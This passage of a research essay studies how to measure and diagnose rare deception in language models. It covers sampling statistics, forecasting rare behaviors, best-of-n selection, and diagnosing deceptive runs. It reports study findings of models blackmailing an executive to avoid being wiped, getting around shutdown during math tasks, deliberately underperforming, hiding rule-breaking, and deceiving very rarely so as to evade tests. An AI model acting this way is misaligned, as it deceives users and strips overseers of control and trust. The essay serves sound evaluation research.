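The many-attempts definition uses the first meaning. If *p* is a prompt's elicitation probability, all *n* independent runs are free of deception with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one deceptive run is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At a deception rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one case in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. The average number of cases in those runs is exactly one. The two figures are easy to confuse, and Angell and colleagues do so in a footnote. Their example is a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. They correctly give the average as one harmful answer a day, but they equate this with the formula above, which gives 63%. There would be no harmful answer on 37% of days, and two or more on 26%.

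When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product *np*. A product of 1 gives 63% and a product of 3 gives 95%.

| Deception rate | Chance of at least one case in 1,000 runs | Chance in 1 million runs | Average number of cases in 1 billion runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% | 1 million |
| 0.001% | 1% | almost 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% | 1,000 |
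| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1 |

A test with 1,000 runs would probably find nothing in the last three rows, yet people send language models billions of queries a day. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about ordinary errors. A model that is right 99.9% of the time and one that is right 99.999% of the time both look nearly perfect on a small test, but the first fails 100 times as often.

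Published deception rates are low enough for the number of attempts to matter. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites OpenAI's test of its o1 model, in which a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. At that rate, the monitor would flag 1.7 million of a billion responses.

### Facts that a model seemed to forget

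In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found that models often pass a greedy test of unlearning but fail under repeated sampling. One test question was about a news story in which a Polish bus route to the town of Hel changed its number from 666 to 669. Three versions of a Llama-2 model had supposedly unlearned the story. Their greedy answers were irrelevant text, and none contained the new number. When the researchers took 64 samples from each version at a temperature of 0.2, all three produced "669" at least once.

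The paper's measure, leak@k, is the average score of the most revealing answer among *k* samples. If each answer scores either 0 or 1, this is the chance of at least one leak, averaged over the questions. To estimate it for one question, the researchers generate a larger number of answers, *N*, count the *c* that leak, and work out how often a random selection of *k* answers would include a leak:

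$$1-\binom{N-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}$$

The same formula works for deception. If 2 of 200 runs are deceptive, the estimated chance of at least one deceptive run in 50 is 44%. If none of the 200 is deceptive, the estimate is zero for every *k*, so the formula can't reveal deception too rare to show up in the sample.

In a larger experiment, researchers trained a small Llama-3.2 model on facts about 200 fictional authors, then tried to make it forget 20 of those authors. They drew 200 answers to each question at temperature 1 with no cut-off.

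| Version of the model | Leak score with one answer | Leak score with 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| Unlearned with LoUK | 4.9% | 60.2% |
| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Trained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 62.2% |

LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO in a single answer, but more often when each gets 128 attempts. RULE-GradDiff, the paper's own method, does far better than either because it repeatedly samples answers from the model during training and trains against the leaks it finds. A developer who wants to remove rare deception might also have to train against sampled runs, not just the most likely one.

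The last row shows that a many-attempts score can reflect more than what a model has learned. This version never saw the 20 authors but still scored 62.2%, presumably by guessing. A Llama-2 model trained without the bus story also produced "669" in one of its 64 samples, and 669 is a natural guess for a route that used to be 666. Judged by the 128-answer score alone, BLUR-NPO and LoUK appear to remember less about the authors than a model that never saw them. A many-attempts test for deception needs a similar baseline, such as the same number of runs in which the model has no reason to lie.

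The table also shows why a tester can't put an average rate into the at-least-once formula. If BLUR-NPO's single-answer rate of 10.9% applied equally to every question, 128 answers would produce a leak in almost 100% of cases. The measured figure is 55.2% because the model almost never gives the answer to some questions, even when asked repeatedly.

Leakage barely increased with the number of answers when top-p was 0.2, even at temperature 1, but it increased sharply with no top-p cut-off, even at temperature 0.2. A top-p of 0.2 leaves only one token to choose from whenever the most probable token has a probability of at least 20%, so extra attempts mostly repeat the same answer.

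### Does every model qualify?

The main objection to the many-attempts definition is that nearly every model meets it given enough attempts, because plain sampling can eventually produce any text. A verdict of "deceptive" could then depend more on the number of attempts than on the model.

One reply is to set *n* to the number of runs expected in use. Suppose a model deceives once in a million runs. A company that uses it 10,000 times a year has about a 1% chance of encountering any deception that year, while a chatbot provider with a billion runs should expect about 1,000 cases. This choice gives *n* a practical meaning that matters to both companies. But it also means that two copies of the same weights can get opposite verdicts, and that a model can come to count as deceptive because its use has grown. On Lewis's view, identical copies have identical dispositions, so the verdict must be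 about the deployment.

A second reply is to weight each deception by its harm. A lie that costs $10 and occurs in 1% of runs has an expected cost of 10 cents per run. Concealment of a fraud that costs $1 million, occurring in one run out of a million, has an expected cost of $1 per run, ten times as much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model as the best-aligned that Anthropic had trained by essentially all available measures, but warns that its rare misaligned actions can be very concerning because the model is so capable. It also reports that earlier versions broke rules and then hid what they had done in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing.

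Weighting each lie by its harm avoids the objection because a tiny probability of a trivial lie adds almost nothing to the total. But this replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number that depends on the deception rate. The probability of at least one deception is still the right figure when a single case would be unacceptable.

The third reply is to treat a deceptive run as evidence of a capability, not a disposition. This fits Vetter's view that something isn't disposed to break just because it could break. But one success in a great many attempts is weak evidence even of a capability, as with the model that guessed "669" without knowing the answer. Harding and Sharadin require a capable model to succeed reliably, which would exclude such a case.

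Calling rare deception a mere capability also risks dismissing deliberate behavior, because a low rate does not by itself show that the deception is accidental. Anthropic's evaluations of capabilities related to evading safeguards include "intentionally taking actions very rarely". A model that could restrict its deception to one run in a million would pass almost any sampling test, although its lies would be strategic.

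The first two replies together make the many-attempts definition useful for deciding whether to deploy a model. But both rely on the probability of deception, which the distribution definition already treats as the disposition. The number of runs and the harm determine the disposition's practical consequences.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

If *n* is set by expected use and is in the billions, nobody can run a test that large. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the results of a large deployment from a few hundred or a thousand queries, even if none of them produced the behavior.

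They start by measuring each query's elicitation probability instead of recording whether one run showed the behavior. Two queries that both look safe in a single run may have probabilities of 1% and one in a billion, which makes the first much more informative about what could happen at scale. From these probabilities they define three quantities:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries.
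- The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one case when the model answers each of the *n* queries once.

The aggregate risk extends the at-least-once formula to queries with different probabilities:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

It can be high even if every *p<sub>i</sub>* is low. All three quantities depend on the most dangerous queries, which a small test set is unlikely to contain, so the researchers extrapolate from the most dangerous ones it does contain. They first convert each elicitation probability to a score:

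$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

A higher probability gives a higher score. The next step comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the type called Gumbel. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the chance that a score exceeds a high value *x* is

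$$P(\psi>x)=1-e^{-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}}\approx e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$$

The approximation holds because 1 − e<sup>−ε</sup> is close to ε when ε is small. Among *n* queries, the highest score should be roughly the one that a share 1/*n* of all queries exceed. Setting the right-hand side to 1/*n* and taking logarithms gives

$$x=\mu+\beta\log n$$

So the top score rises in a straight line with log *n*. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set, extend it to the size of the deployment, and convert the result back to a probability.

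In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01% (10<sup>−4</sup>), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1% (10<sup>−2</sup>). The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this trend continues, each further tenfold increase halves the exponent again.

| Number of queries | Forecast probability for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
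| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 32% |

The paper assumes a Gumbel distribution and supports this partly by analogy with the scaling laws of AI training, in which the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily with the logarithm of computing power. Many, but not all, of the measured tails were close to a straight line.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The first experiments concerned dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each of 19 questions, another model wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit the answer. The researchers mostly measured the probability that the tested model would produce one fixed sentence containing the information, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, and compared forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 queries with the results for much larger sets. As a simpler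 alternative, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

The second set of experiments is closer to the subject of deception. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts, the hidden instructions that companies use to set up an assistant, for fields such as sales, law and medicine. It then answered multiple-choice questions under these prompts: 41 about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about moving its weights or other important information elsewhere. In one question, the model chooses between analyzing data for a government agency's existing policies and creating new policies. The elicitation probability is the probability that the model chooses the misaligned answer.

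The paper reports average errors in powers of ten, which correspond to these factors:

| Forecast | Typical error of the Gumbel method | Typical error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst query | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Dangerous information: behavior frequency | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 19-fold | 330-fold |
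| Misaligned actions: worst query | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Misaligned actions: behavior frequency | 11-fold | 12,500-fold |

A minority of very poor forecasts raised the average error to 47-fold, but about 72% of the worst-query forecasts for dangerous information were within a factor of ten. Underestimates, the more dangerous kind of error, made up 34% of these forecasts, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

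The 1.1-fold error for misaligned actions understates the difficulty of the task, because on many questions at least one prompt in the test set already made the misaligned answer more likely than not. On the remaining questions, the typical error was about 1.5-fold. To measure behavior frequency, the researchers counted the system prompts that gave the misaligned answer a probability above 50%. Because there were only two options, greedy decoding would choose the misaligned answer on these prompts. The method therefore predicts how many unseen prompts would produce the misaligned answer under greedy decoding, even if no prompt in the test set did.

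None of these questions tested whether the model deceives anyone, and Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not match behavior on open-ended tasks. The models are old, and the largest deployment was only about 1,000 times the size of the test. But the method requires only an elicitation probability for each prompt, so a tester could apply it to deception by running an agent repeatedly under each of several hundred system prompts.

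The most serious limitation is that the test queries must come from the same source as the real ones and include the same kinds of failure. Suppose an agent lies only when its instructions mention an audit, which happens in one prompt out of 50,000. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including such a prompt, while a deployment with 100,000 has an 86% chance. If the test misses it, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and the line through them contains no information about audits. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a 2026 follow-up, shows mathematically that the method tends to overestimate risk, which is the safer error, but can underestimate it when the test set misses a rare kind of failure.

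Angell and colleagues improved on the fixed-sentence measurement by estimating the total probability of all harmful answers. They had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, used 30% of the 7,725 versions to make forecasts, and found that the forecasts closely matched the results for the other 70%. But the split was random, so most of the "unseen" versions were rewordings of requests that the forecast had already used. The test therefore tells us much less about new situations than about new wordings. Wording alone could greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For Phi-4, one rewording of a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised it from about one in a million to 19%.

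### Measuring rates that are too low to count

A forecast of this kind still requires the elicitation probability of each prompt. If that probability is one in 100,000, ordinary sampling needs hundreds of thousands of runs to measure it. Several methods published in 2026 use importance sampling instead, which means sampling from a modified model that misbehaves more often and then correcting for the modification. If *P* is the original model's distribution and *Q* the modified one's, the estimate from *k* runs is

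$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,J(y_i)$$

where *J* is the judge's verdict. Suppose a particular lie has a probability of 0.01% under the original model and 20% under the modified one. In 500 runs, the modified model tells it about 100 times. Each instance counts for 0.01/20, or 0.0005, so the total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives back 0.01%. Ordinary sampling would have a 95% chance of missing the lie altogether. Angell and colleagues made their modified models by altering the network's internal activity, and matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

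Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often a model fails when safety training has made the failures rare. Their method works out how the training changed each token's probability, then reverses and exaggerates that change until the failure is common enough to measure. In their main example, a model should compare two secret codes without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs usually produce no failures either before or after the training, so a tester can't tell whether it helped. With about 1,000 judged runs, their method can estimate rates down to about one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct measurement.

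In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by training a modified model to produce the rare event. They tested two small models, mostly on events that are easy to check, because they needed independent estimates of the true probabilities.

All these methods can miss kinds of failure that the modified model rarely produces. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, extrapolate from mixtures of a model and a less safe version of it. A reader's comment on their post imagines a model that sometimes calls users "numbskull" and sometimes "buffoon". If the less safe version only uses "numbskull", the forecast misses "buffoon". Similarly, a modified agent that lies by flat denial may be a poor guide to how often the original lies by omission.

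Deception in long agent runs would be harder to measure than any of these examples. The correction *P*/*Q* is a product over all the tokens in a run, so small differences compound over a long reasoning trace and can make the estimate very unstable. The methods also need the model's weights or its full token probabilities, which outsiders can't get for most leading models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by searching over prompts, and tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. But it measured excessive use of resources rather than deception, and its probabilities depend on an artificial distribution of prompts.

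### When a scorer chooses the run

In best-of-n, users see only the run that the scorer ranks highest. If the scorer always ranks deceptive runs above honest ones, the output is deceptive whenever at least one of the *n* runs is, so the at-least-once formula applies. With *p* = 10% and *n* = 16, that probability is about 81%. If the scorer always ranks honest runs above deceptive ones, the output is deceptive only when all 16 runs are, which has a probability of 0.1<sup>16</sup>, or one in 10 million billion.

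Real scorers fall somewhere in between. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give an exact formula for the probability of selecting a particular output *y*, assuming that no two outputs have the same score:

$$P_n(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

*F*(*y*) is the probability that a single run scores *y* or lower, and *F*<sup>−</sup>(*y*) is the probability that it scores below *y*. The same subtraction works for a band of scores, so we can use it to see what happens if the agent's lies fall in a particular tenth of the scorer's ranking.

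| Where the 10% of deceptive runs rank | Share of selected runs that are deceptive, with *n* = 16 |
|---|---|
| Top tenth | 81% |
| Second tenth | 16% |
| Third tenth | 2.5% |
| Spread evenly over all ranks | 10% |
| Bottom tenth | almost 0% |

Lies that rank in the third tenth from the top score better than 70% of all runs, but picking the highest-scoring of 16 runs still makes them rarer, because another run nearly always scores higher. A scorer that rates lies somewhat above average can therefore reduce deception. The effect of selection depends on whether lies are among the very best-scoring runs.

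There is also a general limit on how much best-of-n can change a model's output. Researchers usually measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, they take the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one and average the logarithm of that ratio over the new outputs. It is zero if nothing changes. Beirami and colleagues proved that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_n\,\|\,P)\le \log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

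Earlier papers, including Stiennon and colleagues (2020) and Hilton and Gao (2022), had treated this expression as the exact value. It is nearly exact if every individual output is very improbable, as with long texts, but otherwise it can be far too high. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the expression grows without limit as *n* increases.

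The bound grows only with the logarithm of *n*, but even at *n* = 16, where it is about 1.84, it would allow the deception rate to rise from 10% to about 92%. The exact formula gives a tighter limit of 81%. It also implies that selection can multiply the probability of any behavior by at most *n*, so very rare deception stays rare when *n* is small. But a low divergence doesn't show that best-of-n has preserved a model's honesty.

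Varying the model and the scorer separately shows how each contributes to the rate of deception. If the scorer picks one of *n* = 16 attempts and always prefers lies, a model that lies in 10% of attempts deceives its users 81% of the time. A model that lies in 0.01% of attempts does so only 0.16% of the time, because the scorer can only select lies that the model produces. But with a scorer that always prefers honest answers, the 10% model almost never deceives its users, so the 81% rate depends on both the model and the scorer.

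As with the decoder, the 81% is best described as the whole system's disposition and the 10% as the model's. Someone who sees only the selected answers can't work out the model's rate without knowing *n* and how the scorer ranks lies.

Further training can also make the effect of a scorer's selections part of the model's own disposition. According to Beirami and colleagues, the developers of Llama 2 trained the model further on best-of-n outputs. If a scorer gave high scores to convincing lies, this kind of training would make the model more likely to produce them in a single run, without any scorer.

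## Finding out why the same prompt gives honest and deceptive runs

If the trading agent denies the trade in 10% of runs, it may have a weak tendency to lie every time its manager asks. Or it may lie only when its reasoning arrives at a plan to conceal the trade, which happens in about one run in ten. Its instructions may be ambiguous, so that it takes "protect the company" to require a denial in some runs but not in others. It may also be indifferent between admitting and denying the trade, or too incoherent to hold a stable position. All of these explanations are consistent with a 10% deception rate, but not all of them make the agent strategically deceptive.

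A tester who sees only the agent's text can still look for the cause by changing something and running the agent again.

| Possible cause of the 10% rate | Test | Result to expect if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tendency | Regenerate the run from different points in its reasoning | The chance of a lie stays near 10% until the answer itself |
| Plan reached by a rare line of reasoning | Regenerate the run from different points in its reasoning | The chance of a lie jumps to nearly 100% at one sentence |
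| Ambiguous instructions | State which instruction takes priority | The rate moves close to 0% or 100% |
| Indifference | Add a trivial reason to prefer one answer | The rate moves close to 0% or 100% |
| Incoherence | Repeat questions on which the agent has nothing to gain by lying | The answers contradict each other there too |

An agent can combine several of these causes, and most of the tests can mislead.

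### Regenerating the reasoning from each sentence

Suppose a tester takes a run that ended in a denial, cuts its reasoning trace after each sentence, and generates 100 new endings from each cut. If the agent has only a weak tendency to lie, about 10 of the 100 endings from every cut will contain a denial. If it lied because of a plan, about 10 or fewer will contain a denial when the cut comes before the sentence that introduces the plan, and nearly 100 will when it comes after.

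Macar and colleagues used this method on their blackmail scenario, in which the AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is about to wipe it. They collected 20 traces per model, all ending in blackmail. A judge sorted the regenerated endings into six categories, from accepting the wipe to explicit blackmail.

Deleting a sentence once is a poor test of its importance, because the model often returns to the same idea a few sentences later. The researchers therefore repeated the deletion:

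1. They removed the sentence and let the model continue from that point.
2. They searched the continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the one they had removed.
3. If it was similar enough, they removed it too and regenerated the text from there.
4. They counted the rounds until the idea stopped coming back.

The count is the sentence's resilience. The sentence's effect was measured as the KL divergence between the endings of runs in which the idea never returned and those of runs that kept the original sentence. KL divergence also describes how far best-of-n changes a model's output.

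Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience in all four models. They disappeared after about one to four rounds of deletion, and removing them changed the divergence by only 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome with even odds, a change of that size would shift the probability by two to four percentage points. Planning sentences had a larger effect, but it showed only under repeated deletion. With a single deletion, all the categories looked about equally important.

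Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences are rationalizations more than causes, but they call this a null finding and don't claim it settles the matter. Deleting a sentence about survival doesn't remove the reason to survive, because the prompt still contains the emails about the wipe and an instruction to consider what the assistant's situation means for its ability to pursue its goals. A planning sentence can also express the same motive without mentioning survival.

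A verdict of strategic deception depends more on the agent's plan than on the motive behind it. If an agent writes that it will deny the trade so that its manager doesn't report it, and regenerating the text shows that this sentence produces the denial, the lie is a means to an end. The 10% rate then measures how often the agent forms the plan. To call the agent a schemer, a tester would also have to show that it had an aim its developers and users didn't intend.

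A lie can also develop gradually, without a single decisive sentence. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer. They selected 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt that contained no hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. An agent could drift toward a lie in the same way, through many slightly slanted sentences, and a tester who looked only for a stated plan would miss it.

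Testers also need to be careful about how they edit a trace. When the researchers inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, blackmail rates hardly changed. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

### Reasoning that doesn't reveal the decision

Regenerating a trace can locate a decision only if the trace contains one, and reading the trace may not help. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas with one honest and one deceptive option and asked which was better. They built one dataset, DoubleBind, from scenarios in which honesty has a cost. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The other scenarios came from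 an existing dataset, DailyDilemmas, to which the researchers added similar costs. In one of those, a video game player can win a match and its prize money by secretly exploiting a bug.

The models were Gemini 3 Flash and open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. When the open models had to answer immediately, they favored the honest option about 80% of the time, and reasoning first generally made them more honest. The researchers sampled five reasoning traces per scenario at temperature 1 and compared the first recommendation with the other four. A large share of the deceptive recommendations flipped to honest ones, while honest recommendations seldom flipped. Rewording the scenario had a similar effect. The paper concludes that deception is less stable than honesty.

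But most of the contrast under resampling follows from the fact that honest answers are more common. For two independent runs on the same prompt, a deceptive answer followed by an honest one is exactly as likely as the reverse. If *d* is the overall share of deceptive recommendations, and *F* is the share of each kind that flips, then

$$d\,F_{\text{deceptive}}=(1-d)\,F_{\text{honest}}$$

When *d* is 20%, deceptive recommendations must flip four times as often as honest ones, regardless of how the model chooses. If the model recommended deception 80% of the time, the honest recommendations would flip four times as often instead, and its honesty would look fragile.

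| How a 20% deception rate is spread | Deceptive answers that flip | Honest answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of runs on every scenario | 80% | 20% |
| Half of runs on 40% of scenarios | 50% | 12.5% |
| Every run on 20% of scenarios | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows have the same four-to-one ratio, but the size of the deceptive flip rate distinguishes them. Many deceptive recommendations flipped, so the models can't have had a fixed policy of recommending deception in certain scenarios and honesty in the rest.

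Another of the paper's experiments depends less on the overall rate because it used equal numbers of traces that switched in each direction. The researchers interrupted each trace after every sentence to ask for an answer. Stretches that favored deception were shorter than those that favored honesty, even in traces that ended in a deceptive recommendation.

They also tested whether the model's recommendation can be predicted from its reasoning. They took traces from Gemma 3 27B, half ending in an honest recommendation and half in a deceptive one, and cut each just before the decision appeared, leaving about 1,000 words on average. Gemini 3 Flash, using three different prompts, then predicted the endings. It correctly identified about 97% of the honest ones but only about 53% of the deceptive ones.

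The raters did better than chance at predicting deception. They predicted it for about half of the deceptive traces, which Yuan and colleagues describe as no better than chance, but for only about 3% of the honest ones. Random guessing would have predicted it for about half of each. On this balanced sample, the raters' predictions of deception were therefore right about 95% of the time. The other half of the deceptive traces looked as if they would end honestly.

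In one trace, a babysitter has secretly fed a chicken sandwich to a child whose parents are strict vegetarians. The model calls lying about it a more serious ethical violation than shifting the blame, then recommends that the babysitter claim to have eaten the sandwich. By the time Gemma had to choose, it gave its preferred option a probability above 90%, so the final choice was far from random even when the raters couldn't predict it. In a follow-up on three models, the researchers kept only the first 1,000 words of each trace, which sometimes included the decision. Raters still identified only 70 to 81% of the deceptive endings, compared with 93 to 99% of the honest ones.

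A tester therefore can't rule out strategic deception just because an agent's reasoning contains no plan to deceive. But the experiment measures how often a model *recommends* deception, and a model that advises a babysitter to lie isn't deceiving the person who asked. Yuan and colleagues accept that their method doesn't capture what a model would do itself under pressure. Their results are better evidence of how choices vary and how well reasoning traces predict them than of how often models deceive.

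### Removing possible motives from the prompt

A tester can also change the situation the agent reasons about instead of editing its reasoning. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson recommend reading traces for ideas about a model's motives, then removing each possible motive from the prompt to see whether the behavior changes.

They applied this to whistleblowing by an open model, Kimi K2.5. The model was asked to improve a funding pitch, but the company's files showed that its main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email. The rate fell to 0% when the researchers replaced the file with a mundane one, so the surveillance caused the behavior. Removing only the ethically troubling content reduced the rate to 35%, and reducing it to about 3% took several changes together.

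Some motives had no visible effect until others were removed. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once the researchers removed several other motives. A tester who removes one motive at a time could therefore miss a real one. The model's own explanations were also a poor guide, because the motive it cited most often wasn't the one with the largest effect.

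For the trading agent, a tester could make the trade legal, remove the manager's disapproval of insider trading, or make clear that the manager already knows. If one of these changes lowers the denial rate from 10% to 0%, it probably removed the agent's reason for lying. Small changes to tools and wording can also shift scheming rates, so the tester needs a control that changes the prompt by a similar amount but keeps the reason to lie.

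A model's reason for deceiving may have little to do with the apparent temptation. In one of Aditya and Gerson's scenarios, DeepSeek R1 deceived to stay consistent with its own earlier behavior, which the researchers had written for it. The other models they studied didn't do this. Many deception tests script an agent's earlier actions to save time, so some of the lies they record may continue a pattern the testers began. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (2026) similarly warns that conflicting directives and nudges can produce behavior that is an artifact of the test.

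Any such diagnosis is less certain when the model's full reasoning is hidden. In the comments on *Why Did My Model Do That?*, the researchers say that because they couldn't read the full reasoning of OpenAI's o3, they are less confident in their explanation of why it deliberately underperformed on math problems.

### Shutdown resistance and ambiguous instructions

The clearest evidence about ambiguity comes from a dispute over whether models resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems. Partway through, the models received a message that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown and answered later problems in 88 to 95% of runs.

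When the user's prompt told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the prompt added that the models should allow the shutdown even if it interfered with their task. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the prompt said that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

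In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition.

| What the model was told | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if one is announced | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
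| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

Although only 7% of runs counted as compliant, the model didn't necessarily sabotage the rest, because the researchers counted any other action as non-compliance, including saving its work or looking at a file. In the 16% of runs that failed in the second condition, the model's reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* (2025) reports a small replication with o4-mini, in which resistance fell from about 15% to 0% over 100 runs per condition. With so few runs, the true rate behind the 0% could still be as high as 3%.

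Besides changing the priority, the clarified prompt told Gemini to keep requesting the next problem, because the model sometimes treated stopping altogether as the way to comply. Part of the improvement may therefore come from explaining how to comply.

Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the shutdown resistance better than a survival drive, though a mild preference for survival remains possible. This conflicts with the original paper less than one might expect, since its title, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, also points to the unfinished task. There is more disagreement about whether clear instructions solve the problem. Google DeepMind's experiment did not include Grok 4, the model that resisted shutdown most. Thorstad stresses that this one model out of thirteen accounted for most of the remaining resistance.

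A more basic objection, from a reader's comment on Google DeepMind's post, is that a model that obeys an explicit order may still have worked out that a shutdown would interfere with its goal, and the order may just have outweighed that reasoning. The reply is that the model only needs to have reasoned about its immediate task, and that the experiment gives no further evidence of a general drive to survive. Both explanations are consistent with the model having interfered with the shutdown as a means to an end.

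Suppose the trading agent stops denying the trade when its prompt is changed to prioritize honesty toward its manager. Its earlier denials may still have been strategic deception, because it may have misled the manager to protect the company. The result is stronger evidence against scheming than against deception, since the agent may have been doing what it thought its instructions required. Ambiguity rules out deception only if it affects what the agent means. For example, if the agent took "Did you use the tip?" to ask whether the tip was its only reason for trading, it could sincerely answer "No".

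### When a metric treats every lie as noise

Researchers have also tried to separate consistent failures from random ones by measuring how much a model's answers vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions at least 30 times each and divided their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's central answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of runs around that central answer. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by error. It ranges from 0, when all the errors are consistent, to 1, when they are all inconsistent.

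The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Even within a single question, runs with longer reasoning than the median had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were about as incoherent or more so, although this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected.

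Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at hard tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They warn that this could change if training rewards the wrong thing, though they believe such rewards were not a significant problem in their tasks. They could be a problem for deception, because training can reward a convincing lie.

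Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object to the metric itself. In its main form, the central answer is a geometric mean of the samples, computed from their probabilities. When each sample is a single choice, it has a probability of almost 1 for the chosen answer and almost 0 for the others. One near-zero value is enough to pull a geometric mean close to zero, so nearly all the weight ends up on the most frequent answer. If that answer's share of the samples is *p<sub>m</sub>* and the right answer's share is *p<sub>g</sub>*, the parts are approximately

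$$\text{error}\propto 1-p_g,\qquad \text{bias}^2\propto p_m-p_g,\qquad \text{variance}\propto 1-p_m$$

If the most frequent answer is the right one, *p<sub>m</sub>* equals *p<sub>g</sub>*, the bias is zero, and every error counts as variance. In one of Graham and colleagues' examples, a model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine gets the maximum incoherence score of 1. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125.

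Hägele and colleagues also used a version of the formulas based on squared error. If the trading agent has a two-way choice between honesty and deception, and honesty is the right answer, its variance share under this version is 1 minus its deception rate.

| Deception rate | Share of error counted as variance, main version | Share counted as variance, squared-error version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 99.9% |
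| 10% | 100% | 90% |
| 49% | 100% | 51% |
| 60% | 67% | 40% |
| 90% | 11% | 10% |

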